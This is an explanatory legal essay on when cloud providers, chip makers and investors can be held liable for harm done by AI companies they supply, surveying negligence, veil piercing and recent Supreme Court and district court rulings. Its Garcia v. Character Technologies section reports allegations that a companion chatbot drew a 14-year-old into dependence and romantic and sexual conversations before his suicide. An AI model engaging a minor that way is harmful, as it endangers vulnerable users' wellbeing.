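# Liability and Safety Leverage of Cloud Providers, Chip Makers and Investors for Harm Done by the AI Companies They Supply

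## Who supplies an AI company, and how tort law assigns responsibility

Supplier liability is a company's legal responsibility to pay for harm that its customer causes. The most important suppliers to artificial intelligence (AI) companies are the makers of specialised chips, the cloud companies that rent out computing power, and the investors whose money pays for both. In the United States, supplier liability depends mainly on tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Each state has its own tort law, most of which judges developed case by case long before AI existed.

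### One chatbot and the companies behind it

The delivery company DoorDash runs a voice assistant built on Claude, a model that Anthropic trained. Anthropic is the developer, and DoorDash is the deployer, the company that offers a model, or a product built on one, to users. DoorDash gets access to Claude through Bedrock, a service on which Amazon's cloud division offers models from several developers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, cites DoorDash as an example of a business that uses AI without training its own model.

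Training and running an AI model takes a vast number of parallel calculations, which general-purpose processors handle poorly. Nvidia and AMD design chips for this work and leave the manufacturing to firms such as Taiwan's TSMC. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design AI chips, but customers can only rent time on them. A designer that sells its chips knows the buyer and the first delivery address, but little about what happens to the chips afterwards. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a submission on US export rules, point out that control over a physical chip covers its first export destination but not, directly, its resale. A cloud company can keep restricting access by location. A chip designer can withhold future shipments and, to some extent, software. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, so a developer that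 has built on it cannot easily switch to another company's chips.

Amazon is also the compute provider here, meaning that it rents out the computing power for training and running models. A compute provider knows who its customer is, how the customer pays and how much computing it uses, but may not know what the computing is for. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have policies limiting when they may look at customer data, and that all three offer encryption. Customers of Amazon and Microsoft can hold the only encryption keys. The providers also offer confidential computing, which runs calculations inside isolated hardware that the cloud operator cannot read.

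A compute provider can shut down a developer's business almost completely by withholding service, since a developer without servers has no product. But closing Anthropic's account would stop many harmless uses of Claude along with any harmful one. Amazon can be more selective on Bedrock, where it deals with DoorDash directly and could cut off that one customer.

Amazon and Google also invest in the AI companies they supply. By November 2024 Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic, and Google had put in $2.55 billion. Both are strategic investors, meaning investors that also have a commercial tie to the company, and both reportedly hold shares without votes. Much of the money returns to them through cloud contracts, a pattern the FTC staff call "circular spending". Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. The staff examined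 these two partnerships and Microsoft's with OpenAI, and found that at least one gave the cloud company a right to be consulted, and at least one gave it advance notice of important decisions. The cloud companies also received confidential data on finances and model performance. They can refuse the next investment or the next discount on computing. The staff redacted or anonymised many of the terms, so it is often impossible to tell which company holds which right.

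Anthropic, as the developer, and DoorDash, as the deployer, have detailed control over the assistant. The developer chooses the training data, tests the model, and can retrain or withdraw it. The deployer decides what the assistant is for and who may talk to it, and can listen to calls or switch it off. The user supplies the questions and sees only the answers, and may be harmed by the product or deliberately misuse it.

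### Paying for harm and being able to prevent it

Liability means having to pay for harm, and leverage, from here on, means being able to prevent it. The two often don't go together, though people tend to assume they do.

A supplier's liability for harm does not always match its leverage, meaning its power to prevent that harm. Suppose a shop sells a sealed electric heater with a hidden wiring fault, and the heater burns down a house. The shop had almost no leverage, because it could not have found the fault without taking the heater apart, but it may still have to pay. *Insuring emerging risks* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) explains that under products liability, commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries from the products they sell, which means the victim need not prove carelessness. (Many states have since passed statutes that spare an innocent retailer when the victim can recover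 from the manufacturer.) The electricity company did have leverage, because it could have prevented the fire by cutting off power to the house, but it owes nothing.

A compute provider resembles an electricity company, but it may know far more about its customers. Some researchers want the law to make use of that position. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that compute providers should be legally required to keep records and secure AI systems, among other obligations. These obligations would come from new legislation rather than existing tort law.

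### Negligence, and why it seldom reaches the party that stood by

Most claims for accidental harm are claims of negligence, meaning carelessness. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is also the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current law. A negligence claimant has to prove four things.

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. A judge decides this as a question of law.
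- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken.
- **Causation:** the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is close enough for the law to count it.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

To meet the standard of proof, the claimant only has to show that their version is more likely true than not, which an essay in Lawfare describes as more than 50 percent likely.

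A negligence claim against an AI company can fail on any one element, including damage. Negligence law readily compensates bodily injury, but it covers purely financial or emotional loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Unless the doctrine changes, the customer has no negligence claim against anyone.

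Evidence of breach often comes from what the rest of the industry does. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, finds that courts usually treat the omission of a precaution that most of an industry takes as strong evidence of negligence. The same reasoning ought to apply to suppliers. If most cloud companies began checking their large customers for signs of misuse, a company that did not could more easily be found negligent, provided that it owed a duty in the first place.

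Duty is the hard part of suing a supplier. Generally, people have no legal duty to control others or to protect strangers from them. Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, Justice Kruger (2021) traced this rule to an old distinction between creating a danger and failing to remove one. A passer-by who sees a stranger drowning, for example, generally has no legal duty to help. The opinion gives several reasons why this sometimes ugly rule has lasted: people should be free to choose whether to help a stranger, the amount of unselfishness the law should demand is hard to define, and no workable rule covers cases where fifty people could each have attempted the rescue.

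The facts of *Brown* show how exceptions might work along a chain of companies. Three young athletes sued over sexual abuse by their coach. The defendants included USA Taekwondo, which registered coaches and could ban them, and the US Olympic Committee, which oversaw USA Taekwondo. A duty to protect can arise from a "special relationship" that gives the victim a right to expect protection or gives the defendant the ability to control the wrongdoer. The court of appeal found enough in the complaint for such a relationship between USA Taekwondo and the coach. It found none for the Olympic Committee, which had power over USA Taekwondo but not over the coach. The Supreme Court approved the legal test but expressly took no view on how the lower court had applied it. Still, a company that can suspend a developer but cannot intervene in a particular conversation looks more like the Olympic Committee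 than like USA Taekwondo.

New York's highest court was blunter in *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), which held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to a shooting victim. Stephen Fox was permanently disabled when a friend shot him with a gun that nobody ever found. A jury had awarded him $3.95 million against three manufacturers for careless distribution. The court repeated that a defendant generally has no duty to control third persons, "even where as a practical matter defendant can exercise such control". The judges worried about limitless liability and the unfairness of making one party pay for what another did. They also found that the chain from factory to wholesaler to shop to gunman was too long, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that better marketing would have kept the gun out of the friend's hands.

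Neither case settles the matter for AI suppliers, because a supplier has sold something and so is not really a bystander. Kruger's opinion says in a footnote that the ordinary duty of care still applies when the defendant's own conduct has increased the risk, with or without a special relationship. Much will therefore depend on how a court describes the supplier's conduct. The same contract can be described as renting 10,000 chips to a company the supplier knew to be reckless, which sounds like creating a danger, or as failing to police a customer, which sounds like failing to rescue a drowning stranger.

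The RAND primer reports that most American courts will hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling a third party to do harm if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. It adds that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that some courts refuse liability even for foreseeable misuse. This finding concerns developers whose models others misuse. A chip maker or cloud company is one step further removed from the harm, so it should normally be easier to defend.

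### Four ways to reach a supplier

A claimant who wants money from a supplier has four main routes.

The most direct basis for liability is the supplier's own negligence. For example, a cloud company might store a developer's model with poor protection, allowing a thief to copy it and use it to attack a hospital's computers. Because the cloud company was careless in its own work, a court would not need to decide whether it should have controlled its customer, but would still have to consider whether such an attack was foreseeable. A variant called negligent entrustment applies when someone supplies a thing to a person likely to misuse it and knows or should know of the danger.

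A supplier may also be liable for a defective part, such as a faulty chip that corrupts some calculations and causes an AI medical assistant to recommend the wrong dose. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that courts have applied strict liability to makers of components as well as finished goods, even when the maker took all reasonable care. Sharkey would extend this to developers whose models other companies build into their products. One obstacle is that, according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software counts as a product. Another is that complaints about chatbots usually concern a badly designed model running on a sound chip, which brings in the component-part doctrine, the rule on when the maker of a part is liable for the finished product.

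A supplier may also be liable for assisting someone else's wrong, which is generally called aiding and abetting. This requires knowing and substantial assistance, and ordinary sales to the public rarely qualify. The New York judges in *Hamilton* cited an older case in which a manufacturer sold chemicals to a retailer, knowing that the retailer meant to use them in illegal firecracker kits.

The remaining route to liability is ownership or control, and it is the obvious one to try against investors. A parent company that treats a subsidiary's bank account as its own may have to pay the subsidiary's debts. But this is an exception to one of the firmest rules in company law, that shareholders are not liable for a company's debts.

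### Why shareholders usually do not pay

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners, and its debts are its own. Under limited liability, if an investor puts $8 billion into a developer and the developer then owes victims $20 billion, the investor can lose only the $8 billion. This matters for AI because, as the RAND primer warns, liability for harm on a large enough scale could make a developer insolvent. Victims would then look for someone else who could pay, and the investor is likely to have the money.

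Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The wording of the test varies by state, but judges usually require two things. First, the owner and company must have been separate only on paper. Typical signs are mixed bank accounts, missing corporate records, an owner who drains the company's cash, and a company that never had enough money for the risks it was running. Second, respecting the separation must produce a fraud or a serious injustice, and a victim's unpaid judgment is not normally enough. Owning all the shares is not enough by itself, and neither is choosing the directors, which shareholders ordinarily do.

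A minority investor with non-voting shares and separate accounts is far from meeting the conditions for piercing the corporate veil. But it may still be liable for what its own employees do at the developer. The FTC staff found that at least one of the partnerships let employees join the partner company's teams and spend most of their time there. If a cloud company's engineer carelessly built the feature that caused the harm, the victim could sue the cloud company over its employee's work without piercing the corporate veil. The two companies might well dispute which of them employed the engineer at the time.

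### What a court decides when it refuses to dismiss a case

Most AI rulings so far have come at a very early stage of the lawsuit, and news reports often make too much of them. A defendant who thinks a lawsuit has no legal basis can file a motion to dismiss (a demurrer in California). The judge then assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would entitle the claimant to a remedy. Federal judges disregard bare conclusions such as "the defendant was negligent" and require facts that make the claim plausible. At this stage, nobody has testified, and the claimant has usually seen none of the defendant's internal documents.

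If the judge grants the motion to dismiss, the claim is over unless the court lets the claimant file an improved complaint or the claimant wins on appeal. If the judge denies it, the case continues, but the denial shows only that one judge thinks the legal theory could work. The court has not yet decided what the supplier knew, whether it was careless or whether its conduct caused the injury, and the defendant can contest all of this later. A trial judge's order also doesn't bind other courts, although lawyers will quote it to them.

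The California court decided *Brown* on allegations, whereas the New York court in *Hamilton* had the record of a four-week trial and could identify particular points on which the plaintiffs lacked proof.

A denial also increases the pressure to settle, because the claimant can now demand documents and question witnesses, which is expensive and sometimes embarrassing for the defendant. One example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit over harm to a teenager who used a chatbot. The judge refused to dismiss the case in 2025, and by January 2026, according to Ramakrishnan, the parties had agreed to settle it and four related cases before any jury heard the evidence.

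## Supreme Court rulings on services that wrongdoers use

Between 2023 and 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases on aiding and abetting and one on its nearest equivalent in copyright law. The suppliers, which were social media companies, gun makers and an internet provider, won all three. In each case the supplier knew that some people were using its product to break the law, and it carried on as before. None of the cases involved AI, but a compute provider sued over a customer's model would cite all of them.

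### Social media companies and a nightclub attack

In 2017 Abdulkadir Masharipov attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of the terrorist group ISIS and killed 39 people. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, which owns YouTube. The family relied on a federal statute that lets US nationals injured by international terrorism claim damages from anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance". It alleged that the companies had for years knowingly let ISIS recruit, raise money and spread propaganda on their platforms. It also alleged that their recommendation algorithms had shown ISIS material to people likely to watch it, and that the companies had earned advertising money in the process.

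The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Congress had told courts to start from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. Bernard Welch, a professional burglar, killed a man during a break-in. His partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there, but the court held her liable for the death. Tomaszewski explains in an analysis for the Charity & Security Network that Hamilton's bookkeeping had made Welch's stolen goods look like legitimate wealth, a service any thief needs.

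*Halberstam* gives three elements of aiding and abetting:

1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. At the time, the defendant was generally aware of playing a role in something illegal or wrongful.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself.

It also lists six factors for deciding whether the help was substantial: the nature of the wrongful act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. The Supreme Court warned against treating these as a checklist. They all bear on whether the defendant consciously took part in the wrong and meant to help it succeed. Courts also weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a claimant with weak evidence of one needs strong evidence of the other.

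Alassaf's family met the first two elements, because ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew that they played some part in its activities. The claim failed on the third, mostly because the companies gave ISIS only what they offered everybody. Anyone could open an account, the algorithms matched any kind of content to whoever seemed likely to view it, and the companies screened little or no content before users uploaded it. This equal treatment was relevant to intent because it gave no sign that the companies wanted ISIS to succeed. The family also did not allege that Masharipov had used the platforms to plan the attack.

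The family's remaining complaint was that the companies had failed to remove ISIS from their platforms. Failing to act can amount to aiding and abetting, but only on strong evidence of both knowledge and assistance. The family could not identify any legal duty on communications companies to cut off customers who used their services for illicit ends. The Court added that even if such a duty existed, breaching it would not make distant inaction count as knowing and substantial help. It also criticised the appeals court for concentrating on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider's leverage over a developer does little to show whether the provider is to blame.

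The family also alleged that Google had reviewed and approved ISIS videos for a scheme that shares advertising revenue with the people who post them. This claim failed because the complaint did not specify how much money had changed hands, how many accounts Google had approved or what the videos contained. The ruling therefore left some room for other claims. The law firm FBT Gibbons, in *Supreme Court Defines Limits of Social Media Company Liability*, reads the ruling as allowing liability when a company provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group would be enough.

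### Gun makers and dealers two levels down

Two years later, Justice Kagan (2025) wrote for another unanimous court in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. The Mexican government had sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. Mexico said that as many as 90% of the guns recovered at its crime scenes came from the United States.

The federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act blocks most lawsuits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with their products. It makes an exception when a manufacturer knowingly violated a gun law and the violation caused the harm. Helping a dealer make an illegal sale would count, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers.

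The manufacturers sell to distributors, who sell to dealers, who sell to the public. Mexico alleged that a small minority of dealers supplied most of the traffickers, and that the manufacturers knew which dealers these were and kept supplying them. It also alleged that the manufacturers had refused to impose controls, such as a ban on bulk sales, and had designed guns to appeal to cartels. Colt, for instance, sold a pistol bearing the image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

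Kagan had "little doubt" that some dealers sold illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had named neither a particular illegal sale nor the dealers involved. A plaintiff who accuses a company of assisting a category of crime, rather than one crime, has to show assistance that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Mexico itself alleged that the manufacturers supplied honest and dishonest dealers on the same terms. It also gave no reason to think that the manufacturers tracked individual dealers, with whom they did no direct business. Failing to police the dealers was an omission, like Twitter's failure to remove ISIS. The manufacturers' designs also appealed to many law-abiding customers.

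As an example of what would have been enough, Kagan cited *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, a 1943 criminal case about a mail-order pharmacy. A typical doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy was selling one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times the typical amount. It offered him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. It did this after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were getting their drugs from it. The Supreme Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction.

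The pharmacy had therefore been warned, had sold an implausibly large quantity of the drug to a specific, known customer, and had run a sales campaign. Kagan did not say how many of these facts a claimant must prove. She wrote that it was "far from clear" that merely selling to known rogue dealers could ever count as aiding and abetting. That remark was not necessary to the decision, but a supplier that had ignored a warning would certainly cite it in its defense.

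### An internet provider with 163,148 notices

The third case tested how far a supplier can ignore warnings. Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired the firm MarkMonitor to find people sharing songs illegally and trace their internet addresses. In roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices about its subscribers.

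Cox answered repeated notices with warnings and temporary suspensions, and a subscriber could lose service after 13 notices. But it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Cox argued that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified to it. The jury found Cox liable and awarded the music companies $1 billion over 10,017 works. An appeals court set aside the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for supplying a service to people it knew would infringe.

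On 25 March 2026 the justices reversed that ruling in the US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service for infringing. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts. The standard example is *Grokster*, a 2005 case about file-sharing companies that promoted their software as a tool for piracy.
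- **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony itself benefited from this test in 1984, when the court found that its Betamax video recorder had legitimate uses, such as recording a programme to watch later.

Cox had done neither. It had discouraged piracy, if half-heartedly, and people use the internet for many other things. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it was not enough to make Cox liable. Ochoa, a law professor, points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that appeals courts had accepted a looser test for more than 50 years, under which a company was liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. The majority seems to have discarded that test.

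Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule far too narrow. She wrote that the earlier cases had deliberately left room for other common-law theories, including aiding and abetting. Congress had also offered internet providers protection from copyright suits if they cut off repeat infringers, and she argued that the new rule left them no reason to seek it. Under that rule, she pointed out, a provider would not be liable for selling a connection to a customer who says another company has just cut him off for piracy.

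Sotomayor would let a court infer intent from knowledge when the knowledge is specific enough. If someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, the law can treat the giver as having intended to help, whether or not the giver wanted anyone shot. Cox was not liable under this test because the notices it received identified only the internet connection used for infringement. The infringer might be anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served hospitals, or smaller internet companies with thousands of customers of their own.

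### AI companies after *Cox*

AI companies began citing the decision within weeks. Robertson (2026), in *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal of US copyright*, reported that the Singapore firm Nanonoble was using it against Disney by April. The image company Midjourney has made the same argument against film and television studios. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, expects that copyright owners will generally find it harder to hold AI companies liable for what their users do.

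Without waiting for a ruling, The New York Times dropped its claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users, and the publisher Ziff Davis dropped its contributory claim too. *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits, noted that another group of newspapers had done the same and predicted that most of the remaining claims would also be dropped. These claims all concern liability for someone else's infringement. *Cox* does not affect claims that an AI company itself copied protected works to train a model, because those allege direct infringement.

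Nvidia was less successful in a case about its software rather than its chips. Three authors accused it of giving customers scripts (small automated programs) that downloaded a dataset called The Pile and prepared it for training. The Pile included about 196,640 books, which they say came from pirate libraries. Nvidia argued that the scripts were part of a general-purpose platform for building AI models, which had as many lawful uses as Cox's internet service. In May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar refused to dismiss the contributory claim. *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that Tigar considered only the scripts, and the plaintiffs had alleged that their sole purpose was to speed up infringement. Writing and distributing the scripts could also count as inducement, even without advertising.

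Suppliers are harder to hold liable when a court considers a computing product as a whole, because almost any such product then looks harmless. A claimant has a much better chance if they can isolate one feature built for one bad purpose.

The authors also claimed vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from an infringement it has the right and ability to stop. Tigar dismissed this claim but allowed the authors to try again, because they had shown that Nvidia controlled its own tools but not that it could stop customers from obtaining or using pirated books. A cloud company might find it harder to deny having that ability, since it can switch off a customer's servers. If it charges by the hour, it also earns more the longer an infringing customer's training run lasts. The Supreme Court did not consider vicarious liability in *Cox*, so copyright owners can still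 claim it.

Another early ruling helps claimants who sent warnings. A photographer had sent Twitter, by then renamed X, more than 100 notices about specific stolen images, and according to the complaint, Twitter did nothing. A federal judge in California let the case continue. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says that the judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That footnote is hard to reconcile with Thomas's statement that knowledge and insufficient action cannot create liability by themselves, and a higher court may well disagree with the judge.

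The closest case to a compute provider's position is the New York Times's claim against Microsoft, which supplies computing to OpenAI. The Times's original claim, that Microsoft had materially contributed to OpenAI's infringement, survived a motion to dismiss, but after *Cox* the newspaper needed a new theory. In June 2026, in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), it asked to allege that Microsoft had induced the infringement and supplied services tailored to it. The supporting facts are redacted in the public version. The news site Techstrong reports, in *NYT Escalates OpenAI Lawsuit, Accuses Microsoft of Building Supercomputer to Steal Articles*, that the Times accuses Microsoft of building a supercomputing system to enable the infringement.

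Judge Sidney Stein refused in August to let the Times change its case, but only because it had not shown good cause for doing so that late. In a motion the following month against a group of book authors, Microsoft (2026) noted that Stein thought the new theories had been available from the start. It is therefore still an open question whether a supercomputer built for one developer can be a service "tailored to infringement".

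### Three compute providers and a fraudulent customer

Suppose a gang trains a model to imitate the voices of pensioners' grandchildren and uses it to trick the pensioners out of their savings. The victims cannot find the gang, so they sue the company that rented the gang its computers.

In the first case, this company rents standard servers to thousands of customers and knows nothing specific about the gang. It would almost certainly win. It may know that one customer in a thousand is a fraudster, but the gun makers knew much the same about their dealers and were not held liable. It might have caught the gang by checking its customers more carefully, but Kagan wrote that a company does not aid and abet crime merely because it could have taken measures to reduce it.

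Now suppose that the police write to the company, naming the gang's account and describing the fraud, and the company goes on renting to it. Two of the earlier claims failed because this kind of information was missing. Mexico could not identify the dealers, and Cox could not tell who was using a connection. Here the company knows exactly who its customer is and what the customer is doing. Several of the *Halberstam* factors also favour the victims, because the company is supplying a great deal of help, knows what the help is for, and has continued for months after the warning.

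The company would argue that it treats the gang like any other customer and has merely failed to close an account. That argument would probably succeed under the majority's reasoning in *Cox*, since ordinary servers have many lawful uses and nobody encouraged the fraud. The company would probably lose under Sotomayor's approach if the letter left little doubt about what the gang would do next, but a vague tip would not be enough. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* favor the company but do not settle the matter. Much would depend on whether the court saw each new month of rental as a fresh act of assistance or the whole rental as one long failure to act.

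Finally, suppose that after receiving the letter the company designs a custom cluster for the gang, assigns engineers to keep it running and offers a discount for a longer contract. The company now looks like the pharmacy in *Direct Sales*, because it was warned about a named customer, then gave that customer special treatment and encouraged it to buy more. An aiding-and-abetting claim would have a good chance of succeeding.

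Even so, the custom cluster might pass the tailoring test in *Cox*, because it was tailored to a customer rather than to a crime, and the same chips could train a model to read X-rays. The victims would do better to look for something narrower, as the authors suing Nvidia did, such as software that the supplier's engineers wrote to collect recordings of people's relatives.

Without the letter, the custom cluster proves very little, because building to order for a large customer and giving it a discount is ordinary business. The combination of specific knowledge and special treatment would put a compute provider at risk of liability. Unfortunately, a supplier that asks no questions is safer under these rulings than one that investigates its customers and then does nothing about what it finds.

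### How far the three rulings reach

All three decisions are narrower than they sound. *Taamneh* interprets an anti-terrorism statute, under which the defendant must have assisted an act of international terrorism. Jackson wrote separately to stress that the ruling was narrow, and a commentary in Lawfare argues that the court effectively rewrote the statute by departing from the framework Congress had chosen. *Smith & Wesson* applies federal criminal law because of a statute that protects gun companies. *Cox* concerns copyright, where the majority was reluctant to extend a kind of liability that Congress had never written into law. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) says that the opinion mangles the ordinary meaning of "intent" and may create uncertainty in other areas of intellectual property.

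A fraud victim or a bereaved parent would normally sue under state tort law, on which the state's highest court has the final say. State judges are free to reject the Supreme Court's reasoning, though some will probably adopt it because *Taamneh* draws heavily on old common-law cases. Many states follow a provision of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, that makes a person liable for substantially assisting conduct they know to be a breach of duty. The provision's text includes no requirement that the person want the wrong to succeed. A federal judge in Florida distinguished *Taamneh* when refusing to dismiss a claim that Google aided and abetted the maker of a chatbot.

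The rulings also give little guidance on negligence. Mexico's claims were mostly for negligence, and they failed because a statute blocked them, not because the court found that the gun makers had been careful. Cloud companies and chip makers have no equivalent statute, so they would have to rely on the ordinary rules about duty, which favour them but offer much less certain protection than an immunity.

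The facts differ as well. Twitter could hardly know its users individually, but a company that rents 10,000 chips to one customer has usually negotiated the contract with that customer, which makes it much harder to argue that everyone gets the same service on the same terms. On the other hand, an AI developer's typical wrong is carelessness rather than fraud, for instance releasing a chatbot without enough testing, and the cloud company may not know how much testing was done. If a deployer's product causes the harm, the cloud company may also be two levels away from it, like the gun makers.

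### Section 230 as a defence for cloud hosts

A cloud company might have another defence in Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why a person defamed in a Facebook post can sue whoever wrote it but generally not Facebook. The Supreme Court could have defined the immunity's limits in *Gonzalez v. Google LLC*, which it decided alongside *Taamneh*, but it found that the complaint stated little if any valid claim and did not rule on Section 230.

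Section 230's definition of an interactive computer service is broad enough to include most cloud companies. A developer has trouble using the statute's immunity for its chatbot's answers, because its own model generated them. A company that only hosts the model has a better argument, because someone else's system produced the words. It would lose that argument if it had helped develop the model, because the statute treats anyone partly responsible for creating information as a provider of that information.

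Section 230 immunity also covers only claims that treat the company as a publisher. A parent's claim that the cloud company should have blocked a particular answer is probably such a claim. A fraud victim's claim that the company should never have rented servers to a known criminal is about a business decision, and a court could reasonably let it go ahead. Section 230 also has no effect on intellectual property law, so Cox had to win its case without it.

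## Google and Character.AI: a cloud supplier sued over a chatbot

In May 2025, ten months before *Cox*, a federal judge in Florida allowed a bereaved mother to sue Google over a chatbot built by another company, which Google had supplied with chips and cloud computing. The case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled before trial, so no jury weighed the evidence. It is still useful because the judge applied the ordinary rules on defective parts, assistance and negligence to a company in a compute provider's position.

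### The history that Garcia alleged

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with artificial characters, including fictional heroes, celebrities and supposed therapists. Character Technologies developed the model and offered it to the public. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google over the death of her son. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. Her *Order* (2025) summarises the allegations, which she had to treat as true and which no court has tested since.

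Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had been engineers at Google, where they developed LaMDA, a language model trained on human dialogue. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to the model's text, because people are used to reading words written by a person. Google still encouraged the two men to stay and keep developing the technology.

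They began working on their start-up while Google still employed them, and left in November 2021. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google". She made this allegation "on information and belief", a lawyer's phrase for something the claimant has reason to suspect but cannot yet prove.

The chatbot opened to the public about a year later. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that by March 2023 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue. In May 2023 the company became a partner of Google's cloud division, which gave it access to graphics processors and to TPUs, AI chips that Google designs. In exchange, Google received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can later turn into shares. Google was therefore the start-up's compute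 provider, its creditor and possibly a future shareholder.

On 2 August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal with Google. Google got a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's language model, rehired both founders, hired several other key employees and gave up the convertible note. Reuters' *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO* reported that the company's general counsel immediately became interim chief executive. Garcia claimed that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, then returned to Google, leaving "a shell of a company". Other large AI companies have made deals with the same structure.

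Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. Within a couple of months he was dependent on it. He withdrew from his family, gave up basketball and had romantic and sexual conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones*. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the chatbot and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with one of the characters.

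Google's cloud partnership with Character.AI covered most of the time that Sewell was using the app, so the computing it supplied could have contributed to his death. The $2.7 billion deal came five months after he died, so it could only be evidence of earlier facts, such as how close the two companies already were or what the founders had intended from the beginning.

### Google's reply

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, and that investing in the start-up and providing services to it could not amount to aiding and abetting. When the lawyers who had brought Garcia's case filed another in Texas that December, Google said publicly that it and Character.AI were separate companies (Michigan Public, 2024).

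Google also objected that five of the eight claims against it treated all the defendants as one. Conway agreed that the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but thought it clear enough, because Garcia alleged that the defendants had all worked together to design and market the app. As a result, some of Conway's later findings are about "Defendants" in general, and it is hard to tell from them what Google itself had done wrong.

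All the defendants also argued that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that an app is a service and so falls outside product liability. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed.

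In a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls that distinction nonsensical because nobody can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. If an appeals court agreed with him, the product claims against a supplier like Google would fail along with those against the developer.

### Google as the maker of a part

Florida, like many states, has two rules for when the maker of a component is liable. The maker is liable if the part itself is defective and causes the harm, as when a car crashes because its brakes were badly made. It can also be liable for a sound part if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the design of the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. For example, a company that helps a toy manufacturer fit its powerful electric motor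 into a ride-on car for toddlers could be liable if the car is far too fast and a child is hurt as a result, even though the motor works perfectly.

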